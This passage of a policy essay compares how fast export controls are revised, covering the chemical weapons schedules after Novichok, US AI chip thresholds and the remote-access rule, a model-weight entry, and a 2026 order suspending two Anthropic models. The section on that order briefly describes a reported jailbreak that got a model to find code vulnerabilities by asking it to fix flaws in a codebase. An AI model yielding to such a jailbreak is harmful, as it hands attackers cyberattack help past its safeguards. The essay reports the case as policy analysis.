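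During the 826 days between the Salisbury attack and the new entries, use was banned but these checks were missing. The gap may have allowed Russia to avoid declaring Shikhany, the site where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok work began. Members do not have to declare facilities that they had already dismantled when the change took effect. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site, and Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if it finished before June 2020, it would not have to declare the facility under the new entries.

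### How far a catch-all clause can replace a list

The case for catch-all clauses is strong where the main danger is deliberate misuse. They need no revision when a chemist invents a new molecule, and nobody can evade them by changing one atom. The convention's catch-all clause, the general purpose criterion, already covered the unlisted agent used against Navalny. Costanzi and Koblentz regard it as one of the main reasons the treaty can stay relevant as technology changes. A list can be updated more slowly if misusing unlisted chemicals is still illegal.

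But a ban on misuse gives inspectors little to do before the misuse happens. Routine inspections start from a declaration, and nobody has to declare an unlisted chemical just because someone could turn it into a weapon. The OPCW also needs reference data to identify a substance, and it added data on the new agents to its database only after they were listed. Members can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site whether or not the suspected chemical is listed, but the request amounts to a public accusation against another government.

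Proving intent is the other difficulty. If inspectors find an undeclared plant making kilograms of a Schedule 1 chemical, its owner has broken the rules whatever the chemical was for. If the chemical is unlisted, the inspectors have to show what the owner meant to do with it. The quantity can help show this, because nobody needs a large stock of a nerve agent with no known peaceful use. An innocent explanation is much easier to give when the chemical also has ordinary uses.

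The Navalny case shows how hard enforcement can be even after someone has used a weapon. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to explain the poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not address the questions, and it accused several European governments of misusing the treaty. By late November, 55 states were repeating the request. Listing the agent in advance would not have forced Russia to answer, so the catch-all clause was not the only problem. Declarations and routine inspections also do little against a government that hides a programme and refuses to cooperate.

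A catch-all clause in a treaty may not help a customs officer. In 2021 Canada argued for faster updates to its export control list, saying it could not legally stop shipments of items the international groups had agreed to control until those items were on its own list. National catch-all clauses can fill some of that gap, but only when an exporter or official has a reason to suspect the buyer. Lists are more predictable because a firm can check a product against an entry before selling it, although Kelle notes that even deciding whether a molecule fits one of the broad chemical families can be impractical for someone who isn't a chemist.

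### When the item has many uses

The Novichok entries could be very broad because hardly anyone had a lawful reason to make the chemicals. The US Commerce Department asked companies in August 2019 whether the additions would harm legitimate business. It received no comments, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), and estimated that very few, if any, American commercial facilities produced the chemicals. The department's 2015 proposal on intrusion software, by contrast, had drawn hundreds of objections.

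A general-purpose AI model is more like chlorine than a nerve agent because it has many lawful uses, but in one respect it is harder to control than chlorine. The quantity of a chemical is evidence of its purpose, since a swimming pool needs only so much chlorine. A copy of a model is the same file whether its user wants to write a school essay or attack a hospital's computers, and the purpose can change from one request to the next. A developer who intends only lawful uses can still supply a capability that somebody misuses.

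A catch-all clause for AI could punish harmful use, as criminal law often does already, or forbid developers from supplying a model to anyone they have reason to suspect. The ban on supply could work for a developer that runs the model on its own computers and can watch for suspicious customers. It would do little about open-weight models, because the developer does not know who downloads them or how those people use them.

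This makes the list more important for AI than it was for Novichoks, since testing a model or securing its weights before release requires a rule about which models are covered. It also makes an error in any entry more serious. The CWC puts common chemicals on schedules with lighter duties that depend on the quantity a plant makes or uses. Training compute is the nearest equivalent for AI models, but unlike a fixed quantity of a chemical, a trained model can become more capable through elicitation while its training compute stays the same.

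## US chip export thresholds from October 2022 to November 2026

The United States can change its export rules without any other government's consent, so its controls on AI chips should be close to the best case for fast revision. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Biden administration thought the fast pace of AI would require annual updates. In practice, the government took about a year to close the first gap in the rules and about three years to close the second.

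### Two conditions and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, released the first chip controls on 7 October 2022. They took effect two weeks later. A chip needed a licence for export to China or Macau only if it met two conditions:

- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This figure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on.
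- Its interconnect, which carries data between the chip and other chips, could move at least 600 gigabytes per second.

Interconnect speed matters because a frontier model is too large to train on one chip. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange intermediate results, and a slow connection leaves them idle until the data arrives.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (312 × 16 = 4,992), and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. On 7 November 2022, 31 days after the rule's release, Nvidia confirmed that it was making the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, for Chinese customers. By 21 March 2023 it had also made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the interconnect cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

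Both products were legal. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could leave the processing performance unchanged and reduce only the interconnect speed.

Nvidia had 73 days to respond rather than 31, because the government had told it by letter on 26 August 2022 that the A100 and H100 needed licences, and had described similar limits. BIS released its replacement rule on 17 October 2023, 344 days after Nvidia confirmed the A800. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement already applied to its data-centre chips. By then the A800 had been on the market without a licence requirement for at least 350 days, roughly five times as long as Nvidia took to respond. Nvidia had the easier job, since it only had to slow down part of a finished product, while officials had to find a measure that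 the next modified chip would not evade.

### Performance density

BIS believed that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", so it dropped the interconnect condition. The new rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which is almost the same as the 2022 performance figure. A chip can handle numbers of several bit lengths, and its TPP is the highest of the results calculated for each length.

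According to CSET, officials probably worried that Chinese companies would buy more chips that were each below the 4,800 TPP threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1,600 would have covered those chips, but also gaming chips and discontinued data-centre models that nobody wanted to control. BIS therefore added performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of logic.

The area includes only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors, generally at 16 nanometres or below, and excludes separate memory stacks. Newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more computing into each square millimetre, so density helps distinguish a modern chip from an old one with the same TPP.

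Data-centre chips that reach the main thresholds, a TPP of 4,800 or of 1,600 with a density of 5.92, need a full licence for China. There is also a middle tier, which covers data-centre chips with:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters must apply at least 25 days before shipping a middle-tier chip to China. Chips made only for purposes other than data centres, such as gaming, never need the full licence, though the most powerful ones fall into the middle tier.

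Nvidia's A800 needed no licence under the 2022 rule because, although its TPP of 4,992 exceeded the performance threshold, its interconnect speed of 400 was below the separate threshold for interconnect. Under the 2023 rule, that TPP is enough by itself to require a licence. Cutting it by a tenth, to 4,493, would have brought the chip below the first threshold, but with a logic area of 826 square millimetres its density would have been 5.4, which is still in the middle tier. To avoid the controls entirely at that performance, the chip would need an area of more than 2,800 square millimetres, over three times its actual size.

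| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

A manufacturer cannot get under the thresholds by putting several weak chips on one circuit board, because exporters have to calculate both figures for the whole board. BIS also extended the controls from China and Macau to another 43 countries to make it harder for buyers to route chips through them.

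### The H20, memory chips and the H200

The last chip in the table, the H20, is the one Nvidia designed for the 2023 rule. The trade press had its specifications by 9 November 2023, 23 days after BIS released the rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which the first part of the middle tier begins. The second part begins at a density of 3.2, which the H20 would have reached if its logic area had been 740 square millimetres or less instead of 814.

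The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is a poor substitute for the H100 in training large models. But BIS no longer limited interconnect speed, and the H20 kept the H100's 900 gigabytes per second. It also reads from memory faster than the original H100. Memory speed matters most when running a finished model, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each new piece of text. BIS had chosen the thresholds with training in mind, so they did not cover a chip that was good at running models. The government restricted the H20 by a letter to Nvidia in April 2025, 17 months after the chip's specifications became public.

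The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (December 2024) added export controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. The new entry covered memory sold separately, which made it harder for Chinese chipmakers to build their own processors but didn't stop sales of the H20, which came with its memory already attached.

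The next change loosened the controls. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. BIS issued the necessary rule 36 days later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The H200 still needs a licence, but officials now judge applications case by case, whereas previously they would have refused most of them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, total shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States, and buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

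A comparison of thresholds would miss this change, because BIS did not alter any. A list entry only determines who has to apply for a license, and the government can make a control much stricter or looser by changing how it decides those applications.

### Renting restricted chips abroad

A company can use a chip without possessing it. Suppose a Malaysian firm with no Chinese owners buys several thousand H100s and installs them in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A company in Beijing rents them, sends its training data over the internet, trains a model and downloads it. The chips never enter China, and until November 2026 most lawyers seem to have thought that the rental needed no licence.

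CSET described this gap soon after BIS issued the October 2023 rule. The rule restricted chip sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but both could still rent computing power from cloud providers based elsewhere, including American ones. CSET expected the government to address the gap within the following year.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because of data centres serving Chinese customers and probably also because of smuggling, according to a National Law Review (2026) article. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also included an entry for the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it for the next 18 months.

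BIS announced the replacement on 15 November 2026 and filed the text the next day. It took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

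The limit is 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips. Officials add up what a data centre provides to all such companies. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would therefore exceed the limit, although each alone would be far below it. Separate sites count as one if they share workloads as a single system.

The 12 million TPP limit is quite small in hardware terms, equivalent to 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's more recent B300s, according to the National Law Review article. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. If 758 H100s ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need about a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. A company could rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, but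 combining them to train one model would make them linked. It could run a finished model at separate sites without linking them, because each site can serve its own users.

The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre begins serving Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Sellers must obtain evidence that the data centre has checked who owns its customers. If the operator doesn't provide it, officials presume that the seller knew about the forbidden use. A data centre that was already serving such customers above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

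Some rentals are still legal. The rule exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts users see, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. It also covers only data centres outside the United States, so it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia. BIS now requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent. In that case, the supplier sends monthly reports instead.

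### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS says that some of these rentals were illegal all along. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips going to other countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now interprets that phrase to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises anyone who supplied chips for this use without a licence to report themselves.

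Even if BIS reads the 2023 rule correctly, the old and new controls cover different cases. If a Chinese company rents 400 of the 600 H100s in a small data centre, it uses two-thirds of the computing power, so the supplier would have needed a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. But 400 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 6.3 million, which is below the new limit. If the company rents 3,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a large data centre, the old test doesn't apply, but the new one does, because the aggregate TPP is 47 million.

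BIS's explanation when it introduced the 2023 control gives its position some support. It said it wanted to stop Chinese companies "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training their models. A data centre that a local firm builds for a single Chinese tenant comes close to that description. It would be strange if the tenant could avoid the rule simply by letting another company own the building.

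The case is weaker for ordinary rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress didn't pass it. That support suggests that officials doubted their existing authority, though an agency can ask for clearer authority without admitting that it has none. There is also no mention of a 50% test in the 2023 text.

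Other law firms are also sceptical. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes rental as a gap that the new rule closes. Law firms advise the companies that BIS might now investigate, so they have reason to favour the narrower reading. But Nvidia appears to have taken the 50% test seriously before the new rule came out. Earlier that month, it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

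The answer affects how long the lag was. If BIS is right, a rule against majority rental took effect in November 2023, and the problem was three years of poor communication and enforcement. If the law firms are right, no rule covered rental until November 2026. Either way, suppliers and data centres built a large business believing it was legal, so the 2023 rule can't have restrained them much.

### Procedure and policy

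BIS can move quickly once the government decides what it wants. It issued both the 2023 and 2026 chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency considers public comments. The table separates the time before BIS released each rule from the time the rule then took to become law.

| Change | Before release | From release to legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the A800 | 344 days after Nvidia confirmed it | 6 days for Nvidia, 31 for other companies |
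| Limiting remote access | About three years after the 2023 rule | 4 days |
| Repealing the Diffusion Rule | About 18 months after the government dropped it | 4 days |

Performance density was a new measure, and before release officials had to check it against existing chips to avoid restricting too many of them. This work could account for a good part of the 344 days, though the public record doesn't show how much.

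Three years of inaction on remote access are harder to explain that way. TPP already existed, and the Diffusion Rule had included limits on the total computing power a customer could buy. The delay came more from policy changes and disagreement within the government. One administration published a broad system in its last week, and the next discarded it four months later without agreeing on a replacement. BIS stated in its announcement that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules like this, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

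Russia's veto delayed the EU's chip controls, and the EU adopted the 1,600 threshold about three years after the 2023 American rule. The United States limited remote access only one day before the EU adopted that threshold. While its own officials disagreed, the United States gained no advantage from being able to act alone.

Fast rulemaking also means that companies can point out mistakes only after a rule binds them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers based in some friendly countries, notably Israel, can't obtain one of the two approved statuses under the new rule and face immediate disruption unless they already have the other. WilmerHale notes that the text doesn't define the "significant" computing power that obliges an existing data centre to apply for a licence, although BIS seems to mean the 12 million limit. The firm also doubts that BIS has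 the legal authority for every part of the rule. If a court agreed, the government might have to start again with Congress.

### The costs of a leaky threshold

A threshold that companies can work around may still slow them down. The A800's interconnect was a third slower than the A100's, and the H800's was less than half as fast as the H100's. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes almost seven H20s, plus the extra space, electricity and engineering. CSET expected the 2023 rule to make Chinese companies rely on stockpiles and weaker chips, at least in the short term, and to put their cloud businesses at a disadvantage against American ones. On this view, a control that raises the price of computing is useful even if some companies get past it.

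The H800 is the main evidence that a short gap in a hardware control can affect which models appear long after the government closes it. Nvidia could sell the chip freely to China for about seven months, and chips keep working for years. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024, 14 months after the H800 came under control. The 2022 rule did hinder DeepSeek, whose engineers had to work around the chip's slower interconnect, but V3 was still one of the strongest open-weight models of its time.

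CSET pointed out that the costs also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic chipmakers. If those chipmakers improve as a result, the controls become less effective over time. CSET considered it uncertain how far the restrictions would slow China's military use of AI.

When a company rents chips rather than buying them, the United States can still act afterwards. DeepSeek could keep using the H800s it had bought whatever BIS did, but a company that rents chips in Malaysia depends on an operator who needs American hardware. That operator must now obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

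## US controls on AI models: a listed threshold and an immediate order

Chip rules affect AI models only indirectly, by limiting who can train or run them. The United States has also tried to control models directly. In January 2025 it put the weights of some models on its control list, using a numerical threshold and giving four months' notice, but it never enforced the entry. In June 2026 it sent one company an order that took effect immediately, and the company shut down two models it had released three days earlier.

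### The entry for model weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run the model without the developer's permission and more easily remove its safeguards. As part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration listed the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations under the number 4E091.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives two reasons for its threshold. Weights of models below the threshold were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so requiring a licence for them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected models above it to make weapons development and cyberattacks considerably easier. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

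The licence requirement applied worldwide but exempted companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories that met security conditions. A German company that met them could have received the weights without a licence. Poland was not among the 18, so a Polish company would have needed a licence, which officials would normally have refused. Under the rule, US officials also claimed authority over models trained abroad on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) called the scope of that claim "breathtaking" and doubted that all foreign developers would learn of it, let alone submit to it.

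BIS counted later training towards the threshold. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> would have had a controlled model, because the total was 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Collecting and preparing the training data did not count. This left some doubt about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Producing those answers can take a lot of computing, but the developer could have argued that it was only collecting data. Better prompts or software around a finished model also added nothing to the total, even where researchers can express the improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training that would have had the same effect.

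Published weights were exempt, however large the model. A company could have posted a model far above the threshold online for anyone to download, but would have needed a licence to send the same file privately to a customer in Warsaw. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the time. It judged that the benefits of publication, including those to safety researchers and small companies, outweighed the risks for now.

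### A threshold that could raise itself

The entry's most unusual feature was a second exemption, which tied the threshold to the strongest published model. Call *N* the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as that one, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A closed model trained with fewer than *N* operations needed no licence, so the working threshold was:

max(10<sup>26</sup>, *N*)

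A similar formula applied to anyone who trained a published model further. The resulting model stayed exempt if the additional training used no more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of *N*, whichever was higher.

If the best open-weight model had taken 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and nobody could have matched it with fewer, the threshold for closed models would have risen to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the allowance for further training to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

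| Invented example | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No | Above the original line but below *N* |
| Closed model, 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Yes | Above both |
| The published model plus 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> of private training | No | Within the allowance |
| The published model plus 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> of private training | Yes | Over the allowance, and the total is above *N* |

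This is a form of automatic revision. Wassenaar members have to negotiate a new threshold, but a developer anywhere could have raised the one in 4E091 by publishing a sufficiently strong model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. Automatic revision avoids the problem of obsolete entries, which stay on other control lists for years.

The threshold would also have moved quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an estimate from October 2025 that open-weight models trail the best models by about three months on average. If the threshold had followed open-weight models exactly, a newly released frontier model might have stayed controlled for only about that long. Even that would give defenders some time to prepare, and controlling a model after open-weight models can match it does little except burden exporters.

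Someone still had to calculate *N*, however, and BIS gave that job to the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. BIS also let exporters classify their own models, but it did not specify in its explanation which benchmarks belonged in the aggregate or how to weight them. Two companies could have reached different values of *N* from the same published model, and a company that estimated too high would have exported illegally.

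The formula's count of operations would also have become a poor measure of capability if open-weight developers became more efficient. Suppose one needed only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match a closed model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. *N* would then be at most 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the threshold would stay at 10<sup>26</sup>. The closed model would still need a licence, although anyone could download its equal. BIS said it meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, but the formula would not always have done that.

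The threshold could rise automatically, which would relax the control, but it could not fall below 10<sup>26</sup>. If developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, BIS would have had to write a new rule through the ordinary procedure to control them.

### Why compute thresholds age

BIS said compute tracks performance "given a fixed model architecture". Developers keep changing architectures and training methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

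OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI had found it more useful to spend compute on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, and that this stage was cheaper to expand on a smaller model. Because 4E091 counted post-training, moving work to that stage would not by itself have helped a developer avoid the control, but GPT-5's total compute, including post-training, had probably fallen too.

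A threshold set between those two models would have controlled the weaker one but not the stronger one. Epoch expected this reversal to be temporary, because OpenAI would soon be able to spend much more on post-training. A model trained with a thousand times more compute than another is still very likely to be better. But a legal threshold has to sort models that are close to it, where training compute is least reliable as a measure.

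A threshold can also become too low. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models severalfold each year. At a threefold annual increase, a developer that trains with 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would pass 10<sup>26</sup> in just over two years. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to keep raising the threshold for this reason. Since efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold and growing budgets are a reason to raise it, officials can revise it promptly and still move it in the wrong direction.

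### A temporary listing from 2020

BIS had listed AI software once before, through a faster process. In January 2020 it put a licence requirement on certain software for analysing satellite and aerial images, for every destination except Canada. The requirement took effect the day it was published.

The description was narrow. It covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard type of model for images, to find objects in geospatial imagery. The software also needed a graphical interface for marking examples of the object, and it had to adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation. The entry did not cover programs that lacked the interface or programs that trained a transformer, a newer type of model that developers now often use for images.

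BIS placed the software in a special series of entries for items it wants to control before finding them a permanent place on the list. An entry lapses after a year, but BIS can extend it for two more one-year periods if the United States has proposed an equivalent control to the relevant international group. BIS can extend it further only if the head of BIS finds that national security or foreign policy justifies it. BIS renewed the geospatial entry at least twice, in 2021 and 2022.

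The expiry date made officials reconsider the entry every year, and the condition for renewal pushed them to seek wider agreement. 4E091 had no expiry date or renewal condition, so it would have stayed in the regulations until someone removed it.

### Twenty-two months without enforcement

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials to ignore it.

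The announcement did not repeal the regulation, so 4E091 stayed in the code. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule that Congress had a right to review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the regulation was a rule, but that the planned repeal was not yet ready for review because Commerce had not taken the formal steps.

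A first attempt at those formal steps failed in March 2026. BIS sent the White House a draft on 26 February that would have repealed parts of the Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it 15 days later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Eastland reports in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (2026) that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, and that the government gave no reason for dropping it.

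The repeal finally came with the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS wrote in that rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The entry for model weights had been in the regulations for 675 days without being enforced against any export.

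Its moving threshold was therefore never tested in practice. Nobody knows whether the two agencies could have calculated *N* in time, or whether companies would have accepted their answer.

### The order of 12 June 2026

While 4E091 was still listed, the US government restricted two AI models through a separate order. Asia Times reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended them three days later. Anthropic gave its account of the order that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

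The company received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company described the letter as an export control directive citing national security authorities, but did not name the statute or regulation behind it. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees.

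CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic did so because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Online services don't usually know their customers' nationality, and a company that has only their email addresses and credit card details cannot work out in an evening which of them are American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed to check users' nationality. Anthropic restored access about 18 days later.

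The reasons are poorly documented. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood from conversations that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

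That account comes from a company whose product the government had just restricted, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. They may also have had a good reason to keep quiet in public, since describing a working jailbreak helps people use it. But that doesn't explain why the letter also gave the developer no details, which it needed to fix the problem.

The June directive had little in common with entry 4E091. The entry restricted the transfer of weights but put no new limits on using a model through an online service. It also let companies in the United States and allied countries share weights with their own foreign staff. The directive covered use as well as possession, and it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. Even if BIS had enforced 4E091, the entry would not have stopped a customer in Paris from using Fable 5.

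Restricting access by nationality was also a poor match for the danger that Anthropic described. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one, but the directive left the American with a legal right of access. This mismatch arises whenever a government uses export law to deal with a faulty safeguard, because export law restricts access by foreigners.

The order came three days after the model's release, a shorter lag than any list in the earlier sections achieved. But it applied to only one company. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a comparable capability stayed on sale elsewhere. Other developers also had no listed parameter they could check to find out whether their own models would face a similar order.

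### The H20 letter

Nvidia had been similarly surprised the year before, when the government told it on 9 April 2025 that its H20 chip now needed a licence for export to China. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

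The company had stock and purchase commitments for a product made for a single market. It warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, then recorded $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter that ended on 27 April. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. In August President Trump said the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

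### What firms lose when rules change

Companies often object that fast revision would make planning impossible. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and a developer must commit money to training long before it can sell anything. If the rules may change at any moment, investors will want a higher return for the risk, and foreign customers may prefer a supplier whose government is less likely to cut them off.

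The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and flexible enough to adapt. The three US measures differ a great deal in how transparent, predictable and timely they were.

| | Entry 4E091 | H20 letter | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comply | 120 days from publication, a year for some security measures | None | None |
| Reasons given to the firm | Several pages, published | Risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer | No specific details in the letter |
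| Criteria other firms could check | Training operations and benchmarks | None beyond the chip named and similar products | None published |
| What happened next | Government dropped it two days before compliance | Government promised licences after about three months | Anthropic restored access after about 18 days |

The H20 letter is good evidence for the objection, because Nvidia designed a product to meet the published rule and still lost billions. On the other hand, Nvidia could see the risk. The government had already closed the gap that the A800 used, and any company that builds a product a few points below a threshold is betting that the threshold won't change. Still, officials could have given a few months' notice of a new threshold, and Nvidia would have ordered fewer chips.

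Anthropic had even less guidance, because no published rule set out how resistant to jailbreaks a model had to be. It said the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so officials could have objected earlier. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases, because no developer can completely prevent such jailbreaks.

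The Diffusion Rule complicates the case for long notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented the rule's chip quotas for 2025 to 2027 as a three-year roadmap "to give predictability to industry", but the roadmap lasted only four months. Companies that had prepared for May 2025 wasted their effort and spent money that others saved by waiting. The rollback also cast doubt on the 2023 licence rule for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this older rule was still in force, more than a year after announcing the rollback.

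Two of these changes were sudden orders to single companies, and the third was a new administration discarding its predecessor's policy. None came from a technical body revising a list too often, so they show that unpredictable rules are expensive, not that frequent revision is. The EU changes its dual-use list every year, and exporters can follow each change for months before it takes effect. A threshold that moved every month by a clear formula might be easier to plan for than a fixed one that officials could override by letter.

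### Fast products and fixed dates

One reply to the companies is that they change their own products every few weeks, replacing models, altering safeguards and withdrawing old versions, and expect their customers to adapt. A firm that can rebuild its main product several times a year should be able to cope with annual or even quarterly changes in the law.

This argument is persuasive for models but much less so for hardware. A developer can add a test or a safeguard to its next release, but the owner of a data centre can't replace thousands of chips when a threshold changes. Nvidia's loss came from physical stock. Developers also choose when to make their own changes, and can run the new model before retiring the old one. Anthropic's customers had no such overlap on 12 June. The difference between models and hardware suggests that rules on testing and safeguards could change more often than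 rules on chips, with longer notice for anything that requires construction.

Another option is to revise the rules on fixed dates and keep emergency powers narrow. International ship-safety rules are already revised on a four-year cycle, though an AI list would need a shorter one. A law could, for instance, let officials update thresholds twice a year with 90 days' notice. Between those dates, they could restrict a particular model only if they gave its developer written reasons, and the restriction would lapse after 30 days unless a second body confirmed it. American export law already allows expiry dates, as in the 2020 geospatial entry, which had a one-year limit.

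The H20 letter would have failed under such a law. The chip's specifications had been public for 17 months, so it was not an emergency, and officials would have had two or three scheduled revisions to deal with it. The June directive might have passed if the evidence was good, because the models were only three days old. The directive lasted less than 30 days anyway, so the main difference is that Anthropic would have learned what it was supposed to fix.

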